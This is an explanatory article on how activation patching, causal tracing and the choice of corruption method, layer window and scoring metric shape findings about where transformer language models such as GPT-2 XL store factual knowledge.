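# How metrics, prompts and implementation details change findings about where language models store knowledge

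## What it means to say where a model stores a fact, and how the claim is tested

Knowledge localisation is the branch of interpretability research that tries to find which layers, neurons or connections of a language model hold or retrieve a given fact. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good one predicts "Paris". Training sets the model's millions or billions of numerical weights, and this fact, like everything else the model can do, comes from those weights. A localisation claim is a statement that a fact like this one, or some other behaviour, depends on a particular part of the model.

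People want to know where a model stores a fact so that they can correct it if it is outdated, remove it if it is private or dangerous, or check what the model relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes localisation as the usual first step before editing a model's knowledge or steering its behaviour. It also warns that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. Researchers usually find these components by changing something inside the model and measuring the effect on its answer, and the location they find can depend on how they do this.

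### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokeniser may split "Eiffel" into two or three pieces and leave "Tower" whole. The model has an embedding, a long list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and the computation starts from the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt.

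From there on, every token position has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Layers only add to it, so the final vector at a position is the original embedding plus everything the layers added there. Researchers can therefore single out one component (an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron) and measure its contribution.

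Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions and writes the result at the current one. MLP layers, which some papers call feed-forward layers, work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by one weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neuron activations, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the layer's output as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by how active its neuron is. On this view an MLP layer resembles a key-value memory, in which a neuron detects a pattern such as a name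 (the key) and adds a vector that favours certain next words (the value). This resemblance is a large part of why researchers have looked for facts mainly in MLP layers. In some newer models, such as the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3, an MLP block is a set of alternatives, only a few of which are used for each token, so "the MLP at layer 20" is no longer a single object.

The model multiplies the final vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

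Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the object is the expected next token. Different prompts can express the same triple, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) applies the notation to spoken prompts and treats the probability of the object token as reflecting how strongly the model stores the fact. This convention relies on an inference from what a model answers to what it stores.

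### Activation patching in three runs

Most of the evidence comes from activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activations of its components.
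2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the prompt so that the model loses the answer, for example by writing "The Colosseum is in", and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher gives the model the damaged prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

If "Paris" comes back in the patched run, the component matters for the answer. The size of the recovery is the patching effect:

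patching effect = score(patched run) − score(corrupted run)

Suppose the score is the probability of "Paris", which is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.17 in the patched run. The patching effect is then 0.15. Many researchers divide this effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, here 0.58, and report that the component recovers 26% of the answer. Barez and colleagues point out that this fraction can be hard to interpret, because the gap may be close to zero and the patched score can fall outside the range between the corrupted and clean scores, which makes the fraction negative or greater than 1.

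Repeating the third run for every component gives a map of effects across the model. The best-known such map comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), whose version of the method, causal tracing, pointed to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject.

A map like this can only show components whose activations differ between the two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" are both English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that only represents "the answer is a city" will have much the same activation in both runs. Patching it will have almost no effect, even if the model could not answer without it. To find the components that handle the relation, one would keep the Eiffel Tower and change "is in" to "was designed by".

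The direction of the copy matters too. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose either of two heads can produce the answer "Paris" alone. Denoising marks both as important, because restoring either one brings the answer back. Noising marks neither, because the model still answers correctly when only one is corrupted. If the model needs both heads together, noising marks both and denoising marks neither. Something like the first case occurs in real models. Ferrando and colleagues list among the limits of patching that later components sometimes compensate for an earlier one that a researcher has disturbed.

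### Three different claims

"The model stores this fact in layer 17" can mean at least three things. The claim may be representational: someone can read the fact out of the activations there. It may be causal: changing the activations there changes the answer. Or it may be editable: updating the weights there rewrites the fact. Writers slide between these easily. Meng and colleagues, in a sentence that *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes, report "evidence that these associations correspond to localized, directly-editable computations", which joins a causal claim to an editable one. (They did run a separate experiment for each.)

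Evidence for a representational claim usually comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. For the running example, researchers would train a probe on activations at the last token of many landmarks' names and check whether it predicts the right city for landmarks left out of training. This test needs two controls. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. Training it on activations from other layers shows whether layer 17 differs from them. If thirty layers do equally well, success at one of them does not locate the fact.

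Even a well-controlled probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments on synthetic data in which probes recovered a property well above chance, even though it was random noise irrelevant to the model's task. In a GPT-style model, the activations at "Tower" depend only on that token and earlier ones, so they are identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". A probe that finds "Paris" at that position therefore finds it in both prompts, although only the first requires it.

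A causal claim needs an intervention, such as patching. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which ranks questions about association lowest, then questions about intervention, then questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing a site changes the output under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the site is *the* mechanism. The effect may not even be specific to the fact. Zhang and Nanda note that patching the first few layers of GPT-2 has large effects simply because the first MLP layer influences the output on any task. A causal effect also does not imply that the fact can be read from the site. For example, a head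 may change the answer by shifting which position a later head reads from, without carrying anything from which a probe could recover "Paris".

These tests also rest on assumptions that researchers tend to leave unstated. The paper *Position* (2026) lists three for activation patching: the tested components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive, and the score reflects the property of interest.

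To test a claim that a fact is editable at a site, researchers change the weights there until the model gives a new object, say "Rome", and then evaluate the edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the three standard criteria: the edited prompt gives the new answer (efficacy), paraphrases also give it (generalisation), and prompts about other subjects that shared the old answer, such as the Louvre, still give "Paris" (specificity). Meeting these criteria shows that the site *can* carry the edit. To claim that the site is special, researchers also have to try the same kind of update, with the same budget, elsewhere in the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects that a successful edit at a localised site does not by itself show that editing works better where the localisation is stronger, that the site was necessary, or that it was the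 best one available.

A successful edit is weak evidence about where the old fact was stored. A change in a late layer can override what earlier layers retrieved, and some editing methods leave the original weights unchanged and look up corrections in an external memory. A layer's causal effect on an answer is also weak evidence that the fact can be edited there, because a patch replaces an activation in a single run, while a weight update affects every prompt that passes through the layer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) uses reversible changes to activations, which helps separate the question of how a model accesses its knowledge of an entity from the question of how to make lasting edits.

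Causal tracing and editing tests can agree on where a model stores a fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studies models that fill in masked tokens using context on both sides, including one that started from the weights of the ordinary model Qwen2.5. Causal tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. A separate search for the layers and positions where edits worked best gave the same result.

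### The choices in every experiment

Anyone who runs a patching experiment has to settle seven things, whether or not the paper mentions them.

| Choice | Options for the Eiffel Tower example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One wording or several; one landmark or hundreds; all facts, or only those the model gets right |
| Corruption | Random noise on the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" (Gaussian noising), or "Colosseum" in its place (token replacement) |
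| Units | A neuron, a head, an MLP layer, a block of neighbouring layers |
| Site | Which layers, and which position: last subject token, last token of the prompt, or all of them |
| Direction of intervention | Clean activation into the corrupted run, or a replacement activation into the clean run |
| Score | Probability of "Paris", its logit minus that of "Rome", the change in the whole output distribution |
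| Aggregation | Mean effect over prompts, or the share of prompts with an effect above some threshold |

In the clean run, researchers may replace a component's activation with zero, an average over many prompts, noise, or a value from another prompt. They call this ablation because it removes the component's normal contribution. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can produce activations unlike the model's normal ones, so that the experiment measures the model's behaviour in a state that no real text would cause.

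Researchers pay too little attention to how patching scores are aggregated. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a reported score as an average over a population of intervention tests that the researcher chooses. A mean effect of 0.2 could come from an effect of 0.2 on every prompt, or from an effect of 1.0 on one prompt in five and zero on the rest, which would be very different findings about where a model stores facts.

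The choice of units includes how many to patch at once. Suppose that patching one head moves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally cannot determine whether that effect would be the same if an earlier head had also changed. In their idealised case, the connections between sites are linear and the score is a cubic polynomial in the sites' outputs. With two sites, the polynomial has ten coefficients, and single-site patching determines only seven combinations of them. With five sites, it determines 16 out of 56, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. In trained models, single-site patching detected some of the interaction they predicted but missed much of it. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the interaction was over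 ten times more visible (in mean square) under joint patching in 171 runs. They also tested one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, where changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. A single-site result can therefore sometimes hold when another site changes, but confirming this requires the joint experiment.

### When two experiments disagree

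Two researchers who patch the same model for the same fact can get different maps of where it is stored, for two distinct reasons. The first is error or noise. Twenty prompts give a rougher average than two thousand, random corruption varies from draw to draw, and code has bugs. In these cases both researchers are trying to estimate the same quantity, and their results should converge as they use more samples and fix the bugs.

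The other reason two studies can disagree is that they measured different quantities. Statisticians separate the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability papers to state the estimand explicitly. In the example of the two heads that can each deliver "Paris", denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither, and both results are valid. Testing more prompts makes this kind of disagreement clearer, which helps tell the two kinds apart.

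Barez and colleagues count a finding as stable if it survives changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed, slightly different settings, or a paraphrase of the input. For settings, they propose measuring the gap between the highest and lowest results divided by the average. But whether a paraphrase should matter depends on the claim. A map that changes with the wording counts against a claim about the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), but not against a claim only about how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in".

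Gaussian noising is another such case. Zhang and Nanda suspect that heavy noise breaks a model's normal workings, and they recommend token replacement instead, but they don't call the results from noise illusory. Patching after noising measures how far a component can restore the model's answer when the subject is scrambled, while patching after token replacement measures how far it can switch the answer from one landmark's to another's. Both quantities are well defined, and testing more prompts won't settle which is closer to what the model does when it recalls a fact from ordinary text.

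## Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL: the effect of corruption method and window size

The idea that GPT-style models recall facts in their middle MLP layers comes mainly from experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The paper applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The height of the peak in the resulting map, and whether it is noticeable, depend on how researchers corrupt the subject and how many layers they restore at once.

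### The original experiment

Meng and colleagues wanted prompts that GPT-2 XL could already complete, so they had it continue sentence templates from CounterFact, their own dataset of facts. They kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word, cut each text off just before the object, and drew 1,000 of the resulting prompts at random. The model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27.0% on these prompts.

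For the corrupted run they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of every subject token:

noisy embedding = embedding + ε, where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings over a body of text, so the noise is usually much larger than the signal. Each run was repeated with ten draws of noise. The average probability of the correct token fell by roughly 18.5 percentage points to 8.47%, and restoring a component could recover some or all of that drop.

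They then restored activations one location at a time. The largest average effects were as follows, with layers numbered from 0.

| Restored activation | Location of the effect | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream at one layer | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
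| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 points |

(The appendix of the paper puts the restored score for the residual stream at 15.0%, which would make the gain in the top row about 6.5 points.)

The effect at the end of the prompt was expected, since the model predicts the answer from that position, but the effect at the subject was new. Restoring the residual stream shows that useful information about the subject is present by a given layer, but not which layer contributed it, because the stream at layer 15, for example, contains everything that earlier layers have added. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten at a time, from four layers below the plotted layer to five above it. The MLP peak plotted at layer 17 therefore reflects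 the combined effect of restoring layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's layers.

They had another argument for the importance of the MLP layers that did not depend on windows. They restored the clean residual stream at one layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. Clean information in the low layers apparently has to pass through the middle MLP layers before it can affect the answer.

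From these results, they proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the sum of these properties to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Individual prompts can also differ from the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was part of "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For "Windows Media Player", it was "Windows". When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each prompt, restoring the stream at the last subject token brought the probability to 19.5% on average, compared with 15.0% for the single best layer across all prompts. Some of that difference must come from picking the maximum of noisy results, but some is probably because the effect peaks at different layers for different facts.

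Meng and colleagues tested whether the corruption rule mattered. Noise of only one σ barely changed the model's answers, so it was useless for tracing. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, as did Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings. They also added noise to the token after the subject, in case the last subject token stood out only because it was the last one corrupted. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated at the last subject token. The general pattern also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peak layers differed and early attention had a more visible role in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

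They concluded that causal tracing was robust to the noise configuration. All of these checks, however, exchanged one kind of noise for another.

### Replacing the subject instead

Zhang and Nanda tried token replacement on the same model. A patch copies activations position by position, so the clean and corrupted prompts must have the same number of tokens. They assembled 145 pairs from the prompts of Meng and colleagues, each with two prompts of equal token length and different answers. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", whose answers are Paris and Kyoto. Another is about the sports Honus Wagner and Don Shula played. They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

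GPT-2 XL gives the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these facts, compared with 27.0% on those in the original sample, so the effect sizes in the two studies are not directly comparable. The two corruption methods can still be compared fairly, because Zhang and Nanda ran both on the same pairs. They either added 3σ noise to all the subject tokens or replaced the subject with the other one in the pair. Then they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last subject token, and moved this window through the model.

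Corruption with noise produced the familiar peak at around layer 16. With replacement, the peak was hardly visible, whether the answer was scored by probability or by logit difference. The experiment was repeated with windows of three and ten layers, and across window sizes the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak. GPT-2 Large showed the same contrast with windows of three and five layers.

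Part of the difference may come from the activations that are not restored in the patched run. After replacement, the embeddings and all the unrestored layers carry information about Kinkakuji Temple, which supports the answer "Kyoto", and five restored MLP outputs about the Eiffel Tower have to outweigh it. Noise does not provide consistent support for another answer. Replacement should therefore give smaller effects even if Meng and colleagues were entirely right about the middle layers. However, this explains a lower curve better than a nearly flat one, because the peak would still stand out from its neighbours if every effect shrank by the same factor.

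In some arithmetic tasks, replacing numbers produces sharper peaks than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J two worked examples followed by a problem to solve. The numbers went up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. Of 200 prompts, they kept those the model answered correctly. They corrupted the two numbers in the final problem, either with noise or by substituting other random numbers, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the peak was up to four times sharper with replacement. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result. There is no general conversion from one method to the other, so readers cannot simply discount older results obtained with noise. Nobody could have predicted the direction of the difference from the results on facts.

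### Does noise break the model?

The main objection to Gaussian noising is that it puts the model off distribution. During training, the model receives only the embeddings of real tokens. An embedding with 3σ noise added doesn't correspond to any token, so later layers may respond to it in ways that they never respond to text. A component could then have a large patching effect because it repairs the damage from the noise, even if it plays a minor part in recalling the fact.

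Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in a different task and a smaller model. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and researchers had already mapped the attention heads involved. In late layers, a few "name mover" heads attend from the last token to one of the names and copy it to the output. Which name they copy depends largely on "S-inhibition" heads in earlier layers.

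The test corrupted the second "John" by either token replacement or noise. Replacement changes it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, while noise only makes the name unreadable. Over 500 clean prompts, the name mover heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. After replacement, the pattern was the same with the two names swapped. After noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

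The split alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, since a model working normally could also divide its attention between the two candidates if the giver's name were hidden. Zhang and Nanda got stronger evidence by restoring the clean values of the S-inhibition heads and measuring how much of the logit difference returned, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run. The score was 1.04, a full recovery, when the corruption was done by replacement, but only 0.49 when it was done with noise, and with noise the attention of the name movers also did not return to normal. If noise had only hidden the name, restoring the heads that carry the relevant information should have been enough. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also sends corrupted signals to the name movers by other routes.

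Head 10 in layer 0 normally helps the model by attending from the second "John" to the first and signaling that the name has occurred before. In the noise experiment, it appeared to hurt performance instead, clearly so on two of the three scores. This head reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. On another task, in which the model completes a range of years such as "from the year 1745 to the year 17", replacement picked out several heads that earlier studies had also found, while noise picked out a scattered set with little overlap.

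In the task with names, the results also depended on which tokens Zhang and Nanda corrupted. When they corrupted the second "John", no combination of corruption method and score detected more than one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of the six combinations detected all three.

They call their evidence for the off-distribution explanation tentative, and it should be treated as tentative for factual recall because it comes from attention heads in GPT-2 small. It makes the explanation plausible for the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL, but they did not run an equivalent test on that peak.

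The objection also applies to patching after token replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that the activations inside a model nearly determine one another, so almost any intervention on one of them creates a combination that no real input would produce. For example, although "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" is ordinary text, no text would produce its embeddings together with five MLP outputs from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

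They find it more useful to separate two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value adds misleading information, so that the model processes the prompt as a different one, or as something unlike its training data. On this view, noise risks making the computation incoherent, but keeping the prompt in distribution does not solve the problem, because replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple deliberately adds misleading information.

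### Optimal ablation

If the aim is to find out what the model loses without the subject, the ideal replacement would delete all information about it and add nothing misleading. Li and Janson approximate this with optimal ablation. They replace a component's value with one constant, the same for every prompt, and choose the constant that changes the model's output least:

a* = the value a that minimises the average over prompts x of loss(model on x with the component set to a, normal model on x)

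The constant is the same for every prompt, so it contains no information about any particular one. Because it is the least harmful constant, less of the remaining damage can come from spoofing. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is the average loss of the constants that might be drawn, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant.

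This theorem does not cover Gaussian noising, because the noisy embedding still contains the original one. Token replacement can also leave information behind, since the prompt is still about a famous building after the swap to Kinkakuji Temple. Token replacement also requires a suitable partner for each prompt, which is easy to find for landmarks but may be impossible to find for less regular tasks.

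There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the average value and improve it by gradient descent. As a check, they compared methods for ranking the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. On that task, at least, the ranking from optimal ablation agreed fairly well with the ranking from replacing the names. The correlation with the replacement ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for setting components to zero.

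To trace facts in GPT-2 XL, they replaced the subject tokens' embeddings with the constant, then restored attention or MLP outputs as before. They used the prompts of Meng and colleagues and similar ones from later work, keeping only those the model completed correctly. They tuned the constant on 60% of these prompts and measured effects on the rest. On the held-out prompts, the correct token had an average probability of 30.6% in the clean run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. The lower probability with the constant fits the point that noise leaves some information about the subject intact.

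The next table gives the share of the lost probability that came back when Li and Janson restored windows of five layers.

| Restored outputs | Gaussian noising | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the last token of the prompt, average for windows around layers 15 to 23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| MLP layers at all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
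| MLP layers at the last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

Optimal ablation localized the effect of attention at the end of the prompt much more sharply than noise did. The best window, layers 30 to 34, recovered twice as much as it did under noise, and the windows that seemed to matter a little under noise had almost no effect.

The MLP results give weaker support to the original hypothesis. Restoring the MLP layers at all the subject tokens had about the same effect whether the subject was corrupted with noise or by optimal ablation. But the last subject token alone accounted for 57% of that effect under noise and only 32% under optimal ablation. Li and Janson take this as some evidence that earlier subject tokens matter more than Meng and colleagues thought. The corruption method therefore affects both parts of the original claim, since token replacement weakens the peak over layers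 and optimal ablation weakens the special status of the last subject token.

The optimal constant still depends on several arbitrary choices. One is the set of prompts, since a dataset made up entirely of landmarks could produce a constant that the model treats as a generic landmark. Another is the loss. In the tracing experiments, training minimises the loss that remains after the tested component's clean value is restored. The best constant can therefore differ between components, so the heights on the map may not all be measured against the same damaged run.

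Li and Janson acknowledge that they offer no exact definition of a component's importance. They also note that some spoofing can remain, because there may be no neutral value for a component that always carries strong information about the input. A tuned constant might also activate a mechanism that the model normally leaves idle, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping many spare mechanisms. The researcher must still choose which positions to restore and how many layers to restore together.

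### What a window of layers adds

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because restoring single layers had so little effect. Their best window of ten MLP layers recovered about 35% of the lost probability. In Li and Janson's noise runs, on a similar set of prompts, five-layer windows at the same position recovered 19.3%. As expected, the wider window gave a higher peak.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a whole window of layers at once with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For a five-layer window around layer 4, the sum covers layers 2 to 6. If the layers contributed independently, the two figures would match.

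With Gaussian noise and probability as the score, as in the original study, patching a window of layers together gave a higher peak effect than patching each layer separately and summing the effects. The joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. In most of the other combinations of window size, score and corruption method, the joint peak was at least 20% higher. The single-layer effects, plotted without summing, showed only a weak peak, at layer 15.

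The ratio of the joint effect to the summed effects understates how far the joint effect can exceed that of any single layer. Suppose that each of ten neighbouring layers restores half a percentage point of probability. Their effects sum to 5 points, and with a ratio of 1.59 the joint effect is about 8. A plot of the joint effects would then peak at 8 points in a region where no single layer restores more than half a point.

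Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes for the excess. When a researcher restores only layer 15, layer 16 still receives partly corrupted input and may write corrupted information back into the stream, undoing part of the restoration. Restoring a window prevents this by setting every layer in it to its clean output. Alternatively, the layers may carry out one computation together, such as a large boost to the correct token, that no layer could achieve alone. Measuring the effect as a probability can also widen the gap, because probability is not a linear function of the logits.

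A window effect can still be real. Meng and colleagues proposed that information about the subject builds up over a range of layers, and a joint effect greater than the sum of the single-layer effects is compatible with that. But it would be a mistake to treat the peak as a property of the layer at the window's centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers, turning to windows only if the individual effects are small, and then describing the result as an effect of the whole window.

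Using a window also assumes that layers that work together are adjacent. The single-layer results from optimal ablation give a reason to doubt this. At the last token of the prompt, attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability on their own, much more than any other layer, including layers 31 and 33.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption and searches for sets of components anywhere in the model. Because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the model, the method uses gradient descent instead of testing each set. It allows partial interventions on every component and adjusts their strengths, with a penalty that gradually pushes each strength to zero or full and keeps the final set small. In a test on GPT-2 Medium with WinoGender, a dataset about gender bias, the resulting sets performed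 better than sets of the components with the largest individual effects, and nearly as well as sets from a greedy search that took 229 times as long. The test did not involve facts, but here too, individual effects failed to predict the joint effect.

### Tests on newer models

Noise corruption is still widely used four years later. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, presents causal tracing as a representative technique and repeats the account of early retrieval in MLP layers at the subject tokens.

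The pattern does reappear in newer models when researchers follow the original method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* used 3σ noise and windows of layers, and found an early site in the MLP layers at the last subject token in all four models it traced, including Qwen and Dream. All four also had a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Qwen and Dream had a smaller contribution from attention in the early layers as well. Single layers had little effect, as in GPT-2 XL. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) also corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, on models including LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

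*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) extends the method to mixture-of-experts models. It keeps the 3σ noise but scores the answer by logit difference. It selects layers on one set of prompts and tests them on another, which is a useful safeguard against layers that stand out by chance. However, it patches at the final position of the prompt, so it doesn't test the early site at the subject.

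Outside factual recall, practice varies. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which examines how language models weigh the sources they are given, uses noise at three standard deviations with ten draws and restores one layer at a time in 64-layer models. In some conditions the noise barely changed the answer, so the recovered fraction had a denominator close to zero, and the analysis has to limit the influence of extreme values. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that produce mathematical formulas, avoids noise because of the off-distribution problem. One of its methods takes the replacement activation from a run in which the original operator is replaced with a closely related one.

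Zhang and Nanda's comparison only covered models of up to 6 billion parameters. The newer traces of factual recall described here all corrupt the subject with noise, so they don't show whether token replacement would flatten the MLP peak in those models as it did in GPT-2 XL. The existing 145 pairs would not be enough to test this, because their lengths match under GPT-2's tokeniser but may not under another.

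## Scoring the same intervention by probability, logit difference or KL divergence

A patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. To map which components matter, a researcher has to reduce these logits to one number, and there are several common ways to do it. Switching between them can change which components look important, even though the runs, the model and the intervention stay the same.

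### What each score measures

In the formulas below, z(t) is the logit of token t, r is the right answer, and w is a wrong answer chosen for comparison. If the clean prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one about the Colosseum, r is "Paris" and w is "Rome".

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability | P(r) = exp z(r) / sum over all tokens t of exp z(t) |
| Log-probability | log P(r) = z(r) − log(sum over all tokens t of exp z(t)) |
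| Logit difference (LD) | z(r) − z(w) |
| Normalised logit difference | (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted) |
| KL divergence from the clean run | sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) |
| Top-k accuracy | share of prompts for which r is among the k tokens with the highest logits |

The probability of the right answer can rise because its own logit rises or because its competitors' logits fall. The size of the change also depends on the starting probability P. A small increase δ in the logit of "Paris" raises its probability by about P(1 − P)δ. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, but only 0.009 when P is 0.009 or 0.991. The same small change in the logit therefore changes the probability about 28 times as much when P is 0.5 as it does at either of the other two values.

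Log-probability has this problem only when the probability of the right answer is high. Its factor is 1 − P, which is close to 1 while the right answer is unlikely, so early gains show up almost in full. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the log-probability can rise by only about 0.1 more. Like probability, it can't distinguish a component that raises "Paris" from one that lowers the other leading candidates.

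Logit difference doesn't saturate as probabilities approach 0 or 1. It equals log P(r) − log P(w), because the softmax's sum over the vocabulary cancels. It therefore ignores every token except r and w.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution with that of the clean run. It is zero when the two are identical, so the patching effect is how much the patch reduces it. Each token's term is weighted by the token's probability in the clean run. Restoring the probability of any token that was likely in the clean run therefore raises a patch's score. This includes wrong answers and the relative probability of "Paris" and a word like "the".

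Top-k accuracy changes only when the right answer moves into or out of the top k, and a small shift that does this counts as much as a large one.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) plots several of these scores for one patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability, which then levels off. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, when that answer becomes the model's second choice and then its first, but the rank shows none of the other changes.

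### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens: "Paris", "Rome" and one that stands for everything else. In the corrupted run their logits are 0, 4 and 4. The exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 54.6, so the probability of "Paris" is 1/110.2, or 0.009.

Patching one component adds 2 to the logit of "Paris" and raises its probability from 0.009 to 0.063, a gain of 0.054. If there are three such components, patching all of them adds 6 to the logit and raises the probability to 0.787, a gain of 0.778. That is almost five times the sum of the three separate gains, 0.163. The components don't interact, since their effects on the logit add exactly, but someone who looked only at the probabilities might conclude that they do.

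Suppose patching a different component subtracts 2 from the logit of "Paris". The probability falls from 0.009 to 0.001, a loss of 0.008. This component changes the logit as much as each of the helpful ones does, but its effect on probability is only about a seventh as large. Even a far more harmful component could not score below −0.009, because the probability cannot fall below zero.

The next table gives the patching effects under each score when the clean logits are 6, 4 and 4. With these values, the three helpful patches together fully restore the clean output.

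| Score | One helpful patch | Three helpful patches | One harmful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.054 | +0.778 | −0.008 |
| Log-probability | +1.94 | +4.46 | −1.99 |
| Logit difference | +2 | +6 | −2 |
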